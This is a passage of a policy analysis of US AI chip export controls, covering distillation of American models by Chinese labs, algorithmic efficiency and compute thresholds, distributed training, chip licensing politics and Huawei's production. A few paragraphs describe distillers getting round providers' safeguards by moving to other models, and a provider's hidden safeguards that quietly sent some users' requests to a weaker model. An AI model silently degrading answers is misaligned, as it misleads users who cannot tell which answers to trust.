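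Distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing, according to the Reuters review. A rough calculation suggests why. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba produced 2,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models process, the total would be about 300 billion. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the answers would be less than 1% of that. They could improve a model's reasoning or programming late in training, but Alibaba would still need a lot of chips to train the model up to that point.

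Anthropic similarly argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, since using the teacher model's answers at scale takes advanced chips. Anthropic already supported the controls and so has an interest in this argument, but it is probably right that this takes advanced chips. Distillation also saves the rival some computing, because the teacher's answers come from chips in an American company's data centres.

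People who have followed distillation closely disagree about how much it has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek's R1 model showed "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" like those of its own models. These similarities suggest that R1 learned from OpenAI's answers, but they can't show how much worse it would have been without them.

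The distillers' behaviour is some evidence that they get something valuable. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which it probably wouldn't have done if the answers had made little difference. But a company that relies on distillation always has to wait for another developer to build a better model first. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

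In October Anthropic reported early results suggesting that new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If that holds and Chinese models keep improving as quickly as before, distillation was probably not the main reason for their progress. This evidence would not be conclusive, because labs can also distil other American models.

### Can penalties stop it?

AI developers have a better reason to police distillation than Nvidia has to police smuggling, because distillation helps their competitors. So developers pay for most of the monitoring, and taxpayers pay very little.

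Companies can close accounts, but only governments can impose sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July 2026 that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when covert distillation amounted to intellectual property theft. At a meeting that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft but promised nothing specific, according to a US official.

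The House committee wants BIS to consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List. Zhipu's record suggests that listing them may not achieve much. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, and Anthropic still attributed 3.4 million exchanges to it in the summer of 2026. A listing cuts a company off from American suppliers, but Anthropic was already refusing to sell to Chinese labs. The threat of a listing might work better on Alibaba, which has a large international business to lose.

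The committee also proposes that Congress define "adversarial distillation" as a controlled transfer of technology. Part of the definition would cover any use of a model's answers that breaks terms of service that forbid training a competing system. An AI company could then change what a federal export control covers by rewriting its terms of service. It would be safer to limit the definition to fraud and false identities, which the other parts of the proposal already cover.

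### Honest users pay too

Every check that makes distillation harder also affects legitimate users. Anthropic says its classifiers, programs that sort suspicious requests from ordinary ones, might block a harmless request in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Even at that rate, a service with 500 million harmless requests a day could block up to 500,000 of them. Some developers also had to update their software to keep it working with Claude, and on 24 September Anthropic resumed charging for certain requests that the safeguards block.

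Anthropic has tightened identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters used those routes most. These customers are also the least likely to have a compliance department. Goldfarb and Tucker describe a similar problem with privacy rules, which tend to burden small and new firms most because they have more trouble getting their customers' consent. A customer check that a bank completes in an afternoon may make a student give up, and so may the ownership checks on people who rent chips.

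Safeguards against distillation may also leave honest users unsure which answers to trust. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it sent requests that it classed as distillation, and some about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that users could see when this happened. But Anthropic also used some safeguards that users could not see, and it apologised after complaints. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes its admission that "we made the wrong tradeoff".

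Hidden safeguards have some advantages. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. A hidden one can target a narrower set of requests and make fewer mistakes. But a researcher who unknowingly gets a worse answer may blame her own work or publish a wrong result. Anthropic decided to make the safeguards visible, which is fairer to customers but gives distillers more to study.

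Each company's checks protect only its own models. The news site The Information reported in October, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Its sources said that Anthropic's tighter defences had pushed the labs towards OpenAI. Nobody has published technical evidence for this, but it would be the obvious response, because a lab that wants good answers needs only one strong model with weak checks. Anthropic now shares warning signs with other developers and cloud companies, so that a network of accounts banned by one can't simply move to the next.

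## Does more efficient AI make compute controls costlier each year?

Distillation is one of several ways to get the same ability from less computing. Researchers also find better training methods, improve their data and write software that uses chips more efficiently. As a result, algorithmic efficiency improves from year to year, meaning that a given level of ability needs less computing, while a legal limit on computing stays the same until officials change it.

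If a government leaves its compute limit unchanged as AI becomes more efficient, more capable models fit under the limit and the control's benefit falls. Lowering the limit means watching more and smaller sites, which raises the cost. How quickly either happens depends on how fast efficiency improves, and estimates range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year.

### How fast is efficiency improving?

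The most widely used estimate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the computing needed to reach a fixed performance in pretraining, the long first stage of training, halved every 8.4 months. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of running open-weight models that reach a given score on a hard science test fell at a similar rate, by a factor of 3.2 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months.

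Studies of newer models find faster gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models' results on many tests onto one scale, estimates with its main method that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 6 a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a trend line to the models that reached that level with record-low training compute. On the median trend line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. In an average that gives more weight to the levels the author trusts most, it falls by a factor of 60.

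| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Price of running a model, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, author's forecast for the next year | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that AI training becomes 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It explains that estimates differ so much because few companies disclose how much computing they use, so a handful of models can determine the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training computing. Projecting that one-month gain over a year gives an improvement of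 5¹², or about 244 million times.

Some studies that estimate algorithmic progress assume that all developers are equally skilled at any given time. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* shows that this assumption makes the estimates too low if the developers with the best methods also use the most computing power, and too high if they use the least.

The studies also measure different things, since the 2024 study covers only pretraining while MIRI's includes later stages. Many efficient models learned from larger ones, and researchers usually leave the larger model's computing out of the total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with about 3% of the computing. Estimates that include such models describe how quickly a follower can catch up with a leader, which is faster than anyone could progress alone. Developers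 also tune their models to do well on popular tests. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found it plausible that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 16 to 26 times a year, but thought this overstated real catch-up progress.

Efficiency gains may also depend on how much computing a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that switching from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which today's language models use, accounts for 72% of the measured improvement at 2023 scales. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better methods might yield only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, so the results for large models are extrapolated.

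If that pattern holds, developers with small clusters benefit less from new methods than the headline rates imply. A rate near 10 seems more realistic than 3 for a Chinese company that can distil American models, but even 3 may be too high for a small group working alone.

### What three years of progress does to a limit

Take a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in the abandoned control on model weights. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one H100 performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations a year, so training takes:

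10²⁶ ÷ (1.26 × 10²²) ≈ 7,900 H100-years

That could mean 7,900 chips for a year or 31,600 for three months. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a developer who wants the same ability t years later needs 7,900 ÷ gᵗ chips for a year.

| Yearly gain | H100-years after one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 760 H100s can do it in three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
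| 3 times | 2,600 | 880 | 290 | 3.4 years |
| 6 times | 1,300 | 220 | 37 | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 790 | 79 | 8 | 1.6 years |
| 60 times | 130 | 2 | 0.04 | 11 months |

The last column uses 760 H100s because their combined performance is roughly the 12 million TPP limit on rented computing. A customer who stayed just under the limit would need more than ten years to train this model today. If efficiency tripled every year, the same customer would need less than five months after three years.

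If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, one H100 could train the model in about two weeks by the third year. That is hard to believe, since MIRI's data cover a short period that included the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests, and a gain like that won't necessarily recur every year.

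To keep this ability equally far out of reach for three years, BIS would have to cut the limit from 760 H100s to 28 at the slowest rate in the table, and to three or four if efficiency rises sixfold a year. At $2 an hour for each chip, the $20,000 investigation of a customer's owners would rise from 0.15% of a year's revenue for 760 chips to about 4% for 28 chips and a third for three or four. There would also be many more customers to check. If their number rose in proportion as the limit fell, a limit of 28 chips would require 27 times as many investigations.

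### Some limits need raising and others lowering

Rules with different aims go out of date in opposite directions. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, because it presumes that such models have unusually powerful abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about 5 times a year, so models can cross the EU's threshold while being far from the most advanced. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. The Act allows changes but has no formula for automatic updates.

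Raising the compute threshold makes sense for a rule about the most advanced models, but it would be a mistake for a rule meant to keep one dangerous capability out of reach, because that capability requires less compute every year.

A limit can also be too loose from the start. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order, since revoked, that required cloud companies to report clusters that had fast enough network connections and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. A cluster of 50,000 would have been exempt from that requirement, although it could perform a total of 10²⁶ operations in two months.

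### A lead can outlast a barrier

BIS doesn't have to lower its limits every year if all it wants is for American developers to stay ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the performance a developer can buy as:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

Here fₕ converts money into computing and depends on chip prices, while fₐ converts computing into performance and depends on methods. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also let a developer with a fixed budget reach higher performance, which they call the performance effect. Large investors therefore keep discovering new abilities first,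 even as older ones spread to other developers.

Their argument concerns the order in which developers reach an ability. The delay between them can still shrink. If a leader has R times as much computing as a follower, and both learn of new methods at once, the follower reaches the leader's current level after:

delay in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

Epoch AI's figures put 72% of the computing added since 2022 in the United States and 10% in China, which implies that R is about 7. The delay is then 21 months at a yearly gain of 3 times, 13 months at 6 times and 6 months at 60 times. If both sides also use 5 times as much computing each year, the 21-month delay falls below nine months. The calculation is crude because neither country uses all its chips for one model, but it shows how the lead in time can shrink even when a control preserves the full lead in computing.

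Pilz and colleagues add that leaders can widen the gap by increasing their spending faster than others and keeping their best methods private. A performance ceiling narrows the gap. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra computing power adds almost nothing. Recognising ships in satellite images may be close to such a ceiling. Attacking a well-defended computer network probably isn't, because the defender keeps improving. Even a small lead there could be valuable.

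### How far behind are the chips China can buy?

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured the relative lead in hardware. They collected data on 102 Nvidia data centre chips released since the mid-2000s and worked out which ones restricted countries could have bought under successive American rules. They then compared the fastest of these with the B300, the fastest chip available in the United States.

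| Rules | Fastest chip available in the US compared with the fastest exportable one |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | 3.54 times the TPP |
| January 2025 | 23.6 times |
| January 2025, with H200 sales allowed | 3.54 times |

The 2022 rules left a small gap because Nvidia could comply by slowing the connections between its chips. Under the later rules, the best exportable chip was the H20 until the US government agreed to H200 sales. That decision cut the gap in computing per dollar from 5.16 times to 2.57 times.

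If officials leave a chip limit unchanged, it does more to preserve a lead as chips improve, but less to block a particular ability as AI becomes more efficient. The 16-bit performance of Nvidia's chips doubled every 1.43 years. If total processing performance (TPP) keeps growing at that pace and China can buy nothing better than an H200, the best chips will have about 15 times the TPP of China's in three years. Over the same period, a yearly efficiency gain of 3 times would let each H200 do 27 times as much work on any fixed task.

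Faster chips also make a given amount of computing easier to hide. The rental limit allows about 760 H100s but only about 215 B300s, and those B300s would fit in three racks like the one in Shanghai.

These ratios compare the theoretical peak performance of single chips, so a buyer with enough money and electricity can make up some of the difference by using more chips. They also assume perfect enforcement and no rival supplier. For now, China is limited more by the number of chips it can make than by their quality. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider the H200 only slightly more powerful than Huawei's best chip, but Chinese production capacity was about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, and they cite a forecast of about 2% for 2027.

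Some doubt that any gap will last long, citing Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery from rivals during the Industrial Revolution. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Western governments restrict the equipment for making advanced chips as well as the chips themselves.

### When one level of ability is dangerous in itself

Having better AI than a rival gives the least protection when the rival can do serious harm without the best model. If a rival's model is good enough to help design a biological weapon, for example, a better American model doesn't make it less dangerous unless someone can use the better model for defence.

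Pilz and colleagues think that in cybersecurity, a stronger model could find weaknesses before a weaker one exploits them. Biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that a stronger model doesn't help defenders enough.

A control that is certain to stop working can still provide time to prepare. For a group with a thousandth of the leader's computing power, the delay formula gives about six years if efficiency triples each year, four years if it grows sixfold and less than two if it grows 60-fold. The control could therefore be worthwhile, but only if governments use that time, for example to stockpile vaccines or screen orders for dangerous genetic material.

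In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could achieve a much more ambitious aim, restraining advanced AI development everywhere, if they came to think it too dangerous. In his hypothetical regime, countries ban training runs above a certain size, move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would make the limit useless, and inspect one another. He rates how easily governments could reverse the developments that would undermine such a regime.

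| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Cheating on chip monitoring, AI companies' political influence, refusal of inspections, weak deterrence |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing or new chips, distributed training, failed limits on research, society's dependence on AI, geopolitical change |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms, new methods including heavier computing at run time, and creating or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model |

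The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but his rating for algorithms is convincing, since nobody can make researchers forget a published method. In the extreme case, he says, a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, and controls on computing would be unworkable. He warns that governments may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it, and recommends acting early.

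An export control aimed at one country is easier to maintain than Barnett's worldwide regime. If China obtains an extra 5,000 chips, the American lead shrinks slightly, but Barnett's regime fails if a hidden group of 5,000 chips trains a catastrophically dangerous model. His paper is therefore better evidence about a worldwide halt than about whether BIS can keep slowing Chinese developers.

### Training across several sites

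Large training runs usually take place in one data centre because the chips constantly exchange results. Distributed training reduces that traffic, so chips in different places can work on the same model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

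The same techniques could help a customer that stays under the limit by splitting its rentals among ten operators. With 7,500 H100s in total, it could complete the example training run within about 13 months if splitting the work wasted nothing. The November 2026 rule counts linked sites together, so the law may already cover this. Detecting it is harder, because each operator sees only an ordinary customer sending data over the internet.

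Governments could limit how much data leaves a group of chips. One proposal would give 128 chips fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside, fast enough to send text answers but too slow to exchange training results. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled adversary might disguise that traffic. All of these measures require inspecting more equipment, so distributed training raises the cost of enforcement even if distributed training never works as well as training in a single large data centre.

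### Would a shortage of chips slow the research?

If developing better methods took a lot of computing, chip controls would slow efficiency gains in the restricted country. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 pretraining innovations in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original paper for each innovation to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then estimated how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps.

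Either capping each project at the computing used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 algorithmic innovations Barnett studied. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 could now perform in little more than a day. Nine of the innovations needed hardly any operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some required many chips to test. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, whose existing hardware is probably sufficient.

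The study leaves out some of the computing that developers use. Published papers rarely mention failed experiments, and many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so developers need far more computing to find out which to keep. The sample also excludes later stages of training and everything that closed developers keep secret. But researchers with fewer chips would presumably use them more carefully. The computing behind a typical innovation was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and Barnett estimates that by 2028 the median innovation could need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

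Chinese companies already have far more than that, so his conclusion about export controls seems right for the research itself. A chip shortage can still slow the next step, because the methods that gain most from scale help a developer less if it can't train a very large model.

### Computing after training

Developers increasingly improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which weakens limits based on training compute. Epoch AI's figure implies that, on some tests, a reasoning model does as well as an ordinary model trained with ten times the compute. If so, a developer could train a reasoning model with 10²⁵ operations and match an ordinary model trained with 10²⁶ on those tests.

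Using more computing for each answer makes limits on the total number of chips more useful. Two eight-chip servers can hold a one-terabyte model, so 760 H100s could run about 47 copies. If each answer takes ten times as much computing, those copies produce a tenth as many answers. A country short of chips then has to choose between better answers and more users.

A limit on total chip sales forces that choice, but a limit on the size of each cluster doesn't, because a company can run copies at many small sites. Barnett notes that governments might need to monitor only the big data centres if dangerous abilities require very large amounts of computing at run time. But at the 3.2-fold yearly gain from the price data, a fixed number of chips could produce about 33 times as many answers of the same quality after three years, so monitoring only the big centres would become less effective too.

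### Are chips just the easiest thing to count?

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that computing limits persist because they suit the way export controls already work. Agencies know how to write a numerical threshold, license a shipment and inspect a building. It is much harder to measure what an AI system can do and what someone intends to do with it. In their view, officials have come to treat computing power as a measure of danger, although many useful weapons need very little of it.

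Some military uses of AI don't require a leading language model. Ukraine's forces run small models with millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which are roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 chip. Researchers have found a Chinese dataset for training a model to identify radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

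Gupta and Reddie also cite DeepSeek-R1 as a model trained on chips that complied with export rules. That is weaker evidence against computing limits, because DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s, which had nearly the same processor as the H100 but slower connections between chips. BIS banned exports of the H800 to China in 2023. DeepSeek's engineers found ways around the slow connections, but their hardware was much better than the later rules allowed.

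Gupta and Reddie propose defining dangerous systems by their abilities and intended use, and setting controls with the help of regularly updated tests. American officials could run such tests on published Chinese models, and the results might show which computing limits no longer matter. They couldn't test a secret military model in China, but they can at least try to count the chips that go there. A chip count gives a reasonable idea of how many large models a country can train and run, though it is a poor measure of how dangerous any particular system is.

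Compute controls probably cannot stop small battlefield systems. To do so, BIS would have to restrict modest processors that are already widely available, and it would soon be trying to control ordinary hardware again, as it was with desktop computers in 2000.

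## Why do governments loosen controls they could still enforce?

Smuggling and better software weaken a control gradually, but officials can end one immediately. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies (Mathur 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). Most were Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, or AMD's somewhat faster MI325X, so the total is roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents or more. By comparison, Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

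Very few of the approved chips had arrived by the summer, mostly because the Chinese government held them up. But BIS chose to grant licences it could have kept refusing.

### Who feels the cost?

When a government blocks a sale, the seller knows how much it has lost. The benefit might be a few months' delay to a Chinese weapons project, which few Americans would notice and nobody can put a dollar value on. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Chip controls are an extreme case because one company sells most of the chips.

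Licensing records are also normally confidential. The public learned the details of the approvals only in November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to publish them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

The Gain AI Act met this kind of organised opposition. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wanted to give American customers the chance to buy advanced AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. The Senate passed the measure in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill amid White House opposition, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Eastland reports that Nvidia led the lobbying against the bill. The company argued that it was already serving its American customers and that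 the bill would solve a problem that didn't exist.

At a hearing in December 2026, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight Banks's bill. That figure comes from an opponent, but it is small compared with Nvidia's licensed sales to China, which totaled $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or about $5 million every five hours.

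The Bureau of Industry and Security kept part of the bill's idea in its January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which caps total shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The bureau can change the cap without asking Congress.

### What do sellers actually lose?

An export control costs a company more when few other buyers want the product. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for China, so it had few other buyers when the US government restricted the chip in April 2025. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for supplies it had agreed to buy.

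Nvidia's newest chips are in a different position because the company can't make enough of them to meet demand. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on rented computing might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is 10–14% of a year's revenue at the latest quarterly rate of $107.6 billion (Mathur, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, 2026). But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders. If she was right, Nvidia loses very little money now because of the rule, though it does lose some customers it might want later.

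Companies that build chipmaking equipment depend more on China than Nvidia does. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts licensed sales to China at about 2% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA each earned more than 30% of their fiscal 2025 sales there, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, expects about 20% of its sales to come from China this year.

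*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani and other economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere, measures such losses across many industries. It covers American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell relative to the market, which cut their combined market value by about $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They stopped supplying some Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries.

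The study is good evidence that export controls hurt ordinary suppliers, who can't easily find new customers. It offers little evidence about a company with a backlog of orders, and most of the controls it covers targeted individual Chinese customers and predate the AI boom. It also doesn't measure the security benefit, so it can't show whether the losses were worth it.

The US government now also has a financial interest in the sales. It charges 25% on the H200s that go to China. If it collected that on all $2.4 billion, it received about $600 million in one quarter, roughly five times BIS's enforcement budget for the year. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a statute bars BIS from charging fees for licences. That may be why the H200s have to pass through the United States on their way from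 Taiwan to China, which lets the government charge an import tariff.

### Controls as bargaining chips

China can also make a control expensive by retaliating. It refines most of the world's rare earths, the metals used in the strong magnets that carmakers and arms manufacturers need. In 2025 it began requiring export licences for several of these metals.

In May 2025 BIS told the makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. Three companies dominate this software, so the requirement would have been among the easiest controls to enforce. BIS withdrew it in July, less than six weeks later, after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American firms.

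Controls on the H20 followed a similar course. The administration restricted the chip in April but said in July that it would let sales resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the talks on rare earths. He also argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that Chinese developers should keep relying on American technology. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in return for 15% of the proceeds.

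Some former officials objected that Washington had previously refused to negotiate over export controls. Their objection is reasonable, because a country that gets one control lifted by withholding magnets learns that withholding them works. The Congressional Research Service reports that China later pressed for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

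A government can also loosen controls by not updating them. BIS reportedly held back new measures against China during the tariff talks. In July 2026 Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to an export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters). Chinese companies often restructure to escape existing listings, so a list covers less each year if it isn't updated.

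China then turned down much of the access it had won. After the H20 approval, Chinese officials raised security concerns about the chip and effectively blacklisted another that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In September 2025 China's competition regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of an earlier merger approval. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Beijing was pressing for better chips. Beijing may also have wanted to keep customers for Huawei.

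### 880,000 approvals, few deliveries

When President Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, he said they would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business. His administration also argued that the chips on offer were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

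Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved about a quarter of them. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that 150,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. The Pentagon lists all four companies as linked to China's military, and together they account for 31% of the total approved. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review. Commerce replied that the January rule had added significant national security requirements.

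None of the chips had reached China by May. In July Kessler said that shipments had begun but were very few, and in August ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries. By then China was licensing imports case by case, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run the chips, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* notes.

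According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Reuters later reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. That first number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would come to only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of those chips as sold or the 600,000 figure is too high.

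On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, but gave no reason. By then the company was under heavy political pressure at home, and Beijing was refusing most of the deliveries anyway.

### Does keeping Nvidia out build up Huawei?

Nvidia and AMD mainly argue that tighter limits would speed up the growth of China's chip industry, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. A Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei. Huawei spends the money on better chips, its customers write software for them, and eventually it competes with Nvidia around the world.

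The first step only helps Huawei if it can make more chips when more customers want them. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each company will produce in 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% using the ends of Epoch's ranges most favorable to Huawei. These figures are theoretical, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real gap wider. But Huawei's chips are cheaper, and its best one may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, which matters a lot for running trained models.

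The main bottleneck is memory. According to Epoch AI, about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile will probably run out this year. Another 750,000 use slower memory. Chinese factories can supply enough HBM for only about 240,000.

China's own supply of usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is growing quickly and should rise from 1/73 of the supply available to Nvidia in 2026 to 1/11 in 2028. But by then Nvidia will get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei, so Huawei would produce about 1% of Nvidia's total computing power (1/11 × 1/9) if it used only Chinese memory.

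A shortage like this undermines Trump's reason for allowing H200 sales to China. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, H200 sales add to China's computing power without taking customers from Huawei.

But forecasts of Huawei's production have been too low before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would produce 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and considered this very aggressive. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei produced about that many. The Council still expected Huawei to fall further behind because Nvidia is growing faster.

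Nvidia's competitors are gaining in China. The research firm Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years, and TrendForce, another research firm, forecast that Chinese suppliers would take about half of the high-end market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Market share is a poor measure of progress here. If a company with 66% of a market leaves, its rivals' share rises from 34% to 100% even if they make no extra chips. The $12 billion that Huawei expects to earn is more meaningful, since Huawei can use it to pay engineers and persuade memory makers to build new factories.

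Software is probably the best reason to worry that export controls will strengthen Huawei. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. Every Chinese team that has to use Huawei's system finds bugs and writes tools that help the next team. These improvements don't depend on how many chips Huawei sells next year, and they would be hard to reverse.

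But selling the H200 may not prevent it. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese vendors are under pressure to meet up to 80% of demand from domestic sources. When Washington offered hundreds of thousands of better chips, Beijing kept most of them out. Nvidia's absence is therefore due in large part to Chinese policy as well as American controls. The two are connected, because China wouldn't want to depend on a supplier whose government bans a chip in April and allows it in July.

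### Which growth did the controls cause?

China planned to replace foreign chip technology before the United States restricted it. In 2014 its government set the goal of a world-leading chip industry by 2030. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a detailed plan that followed in September 2015, with targets for replacing imported equipment. The United States imposed the first big restriction of the current series in April 2018, on the telecommunications company ZTE.

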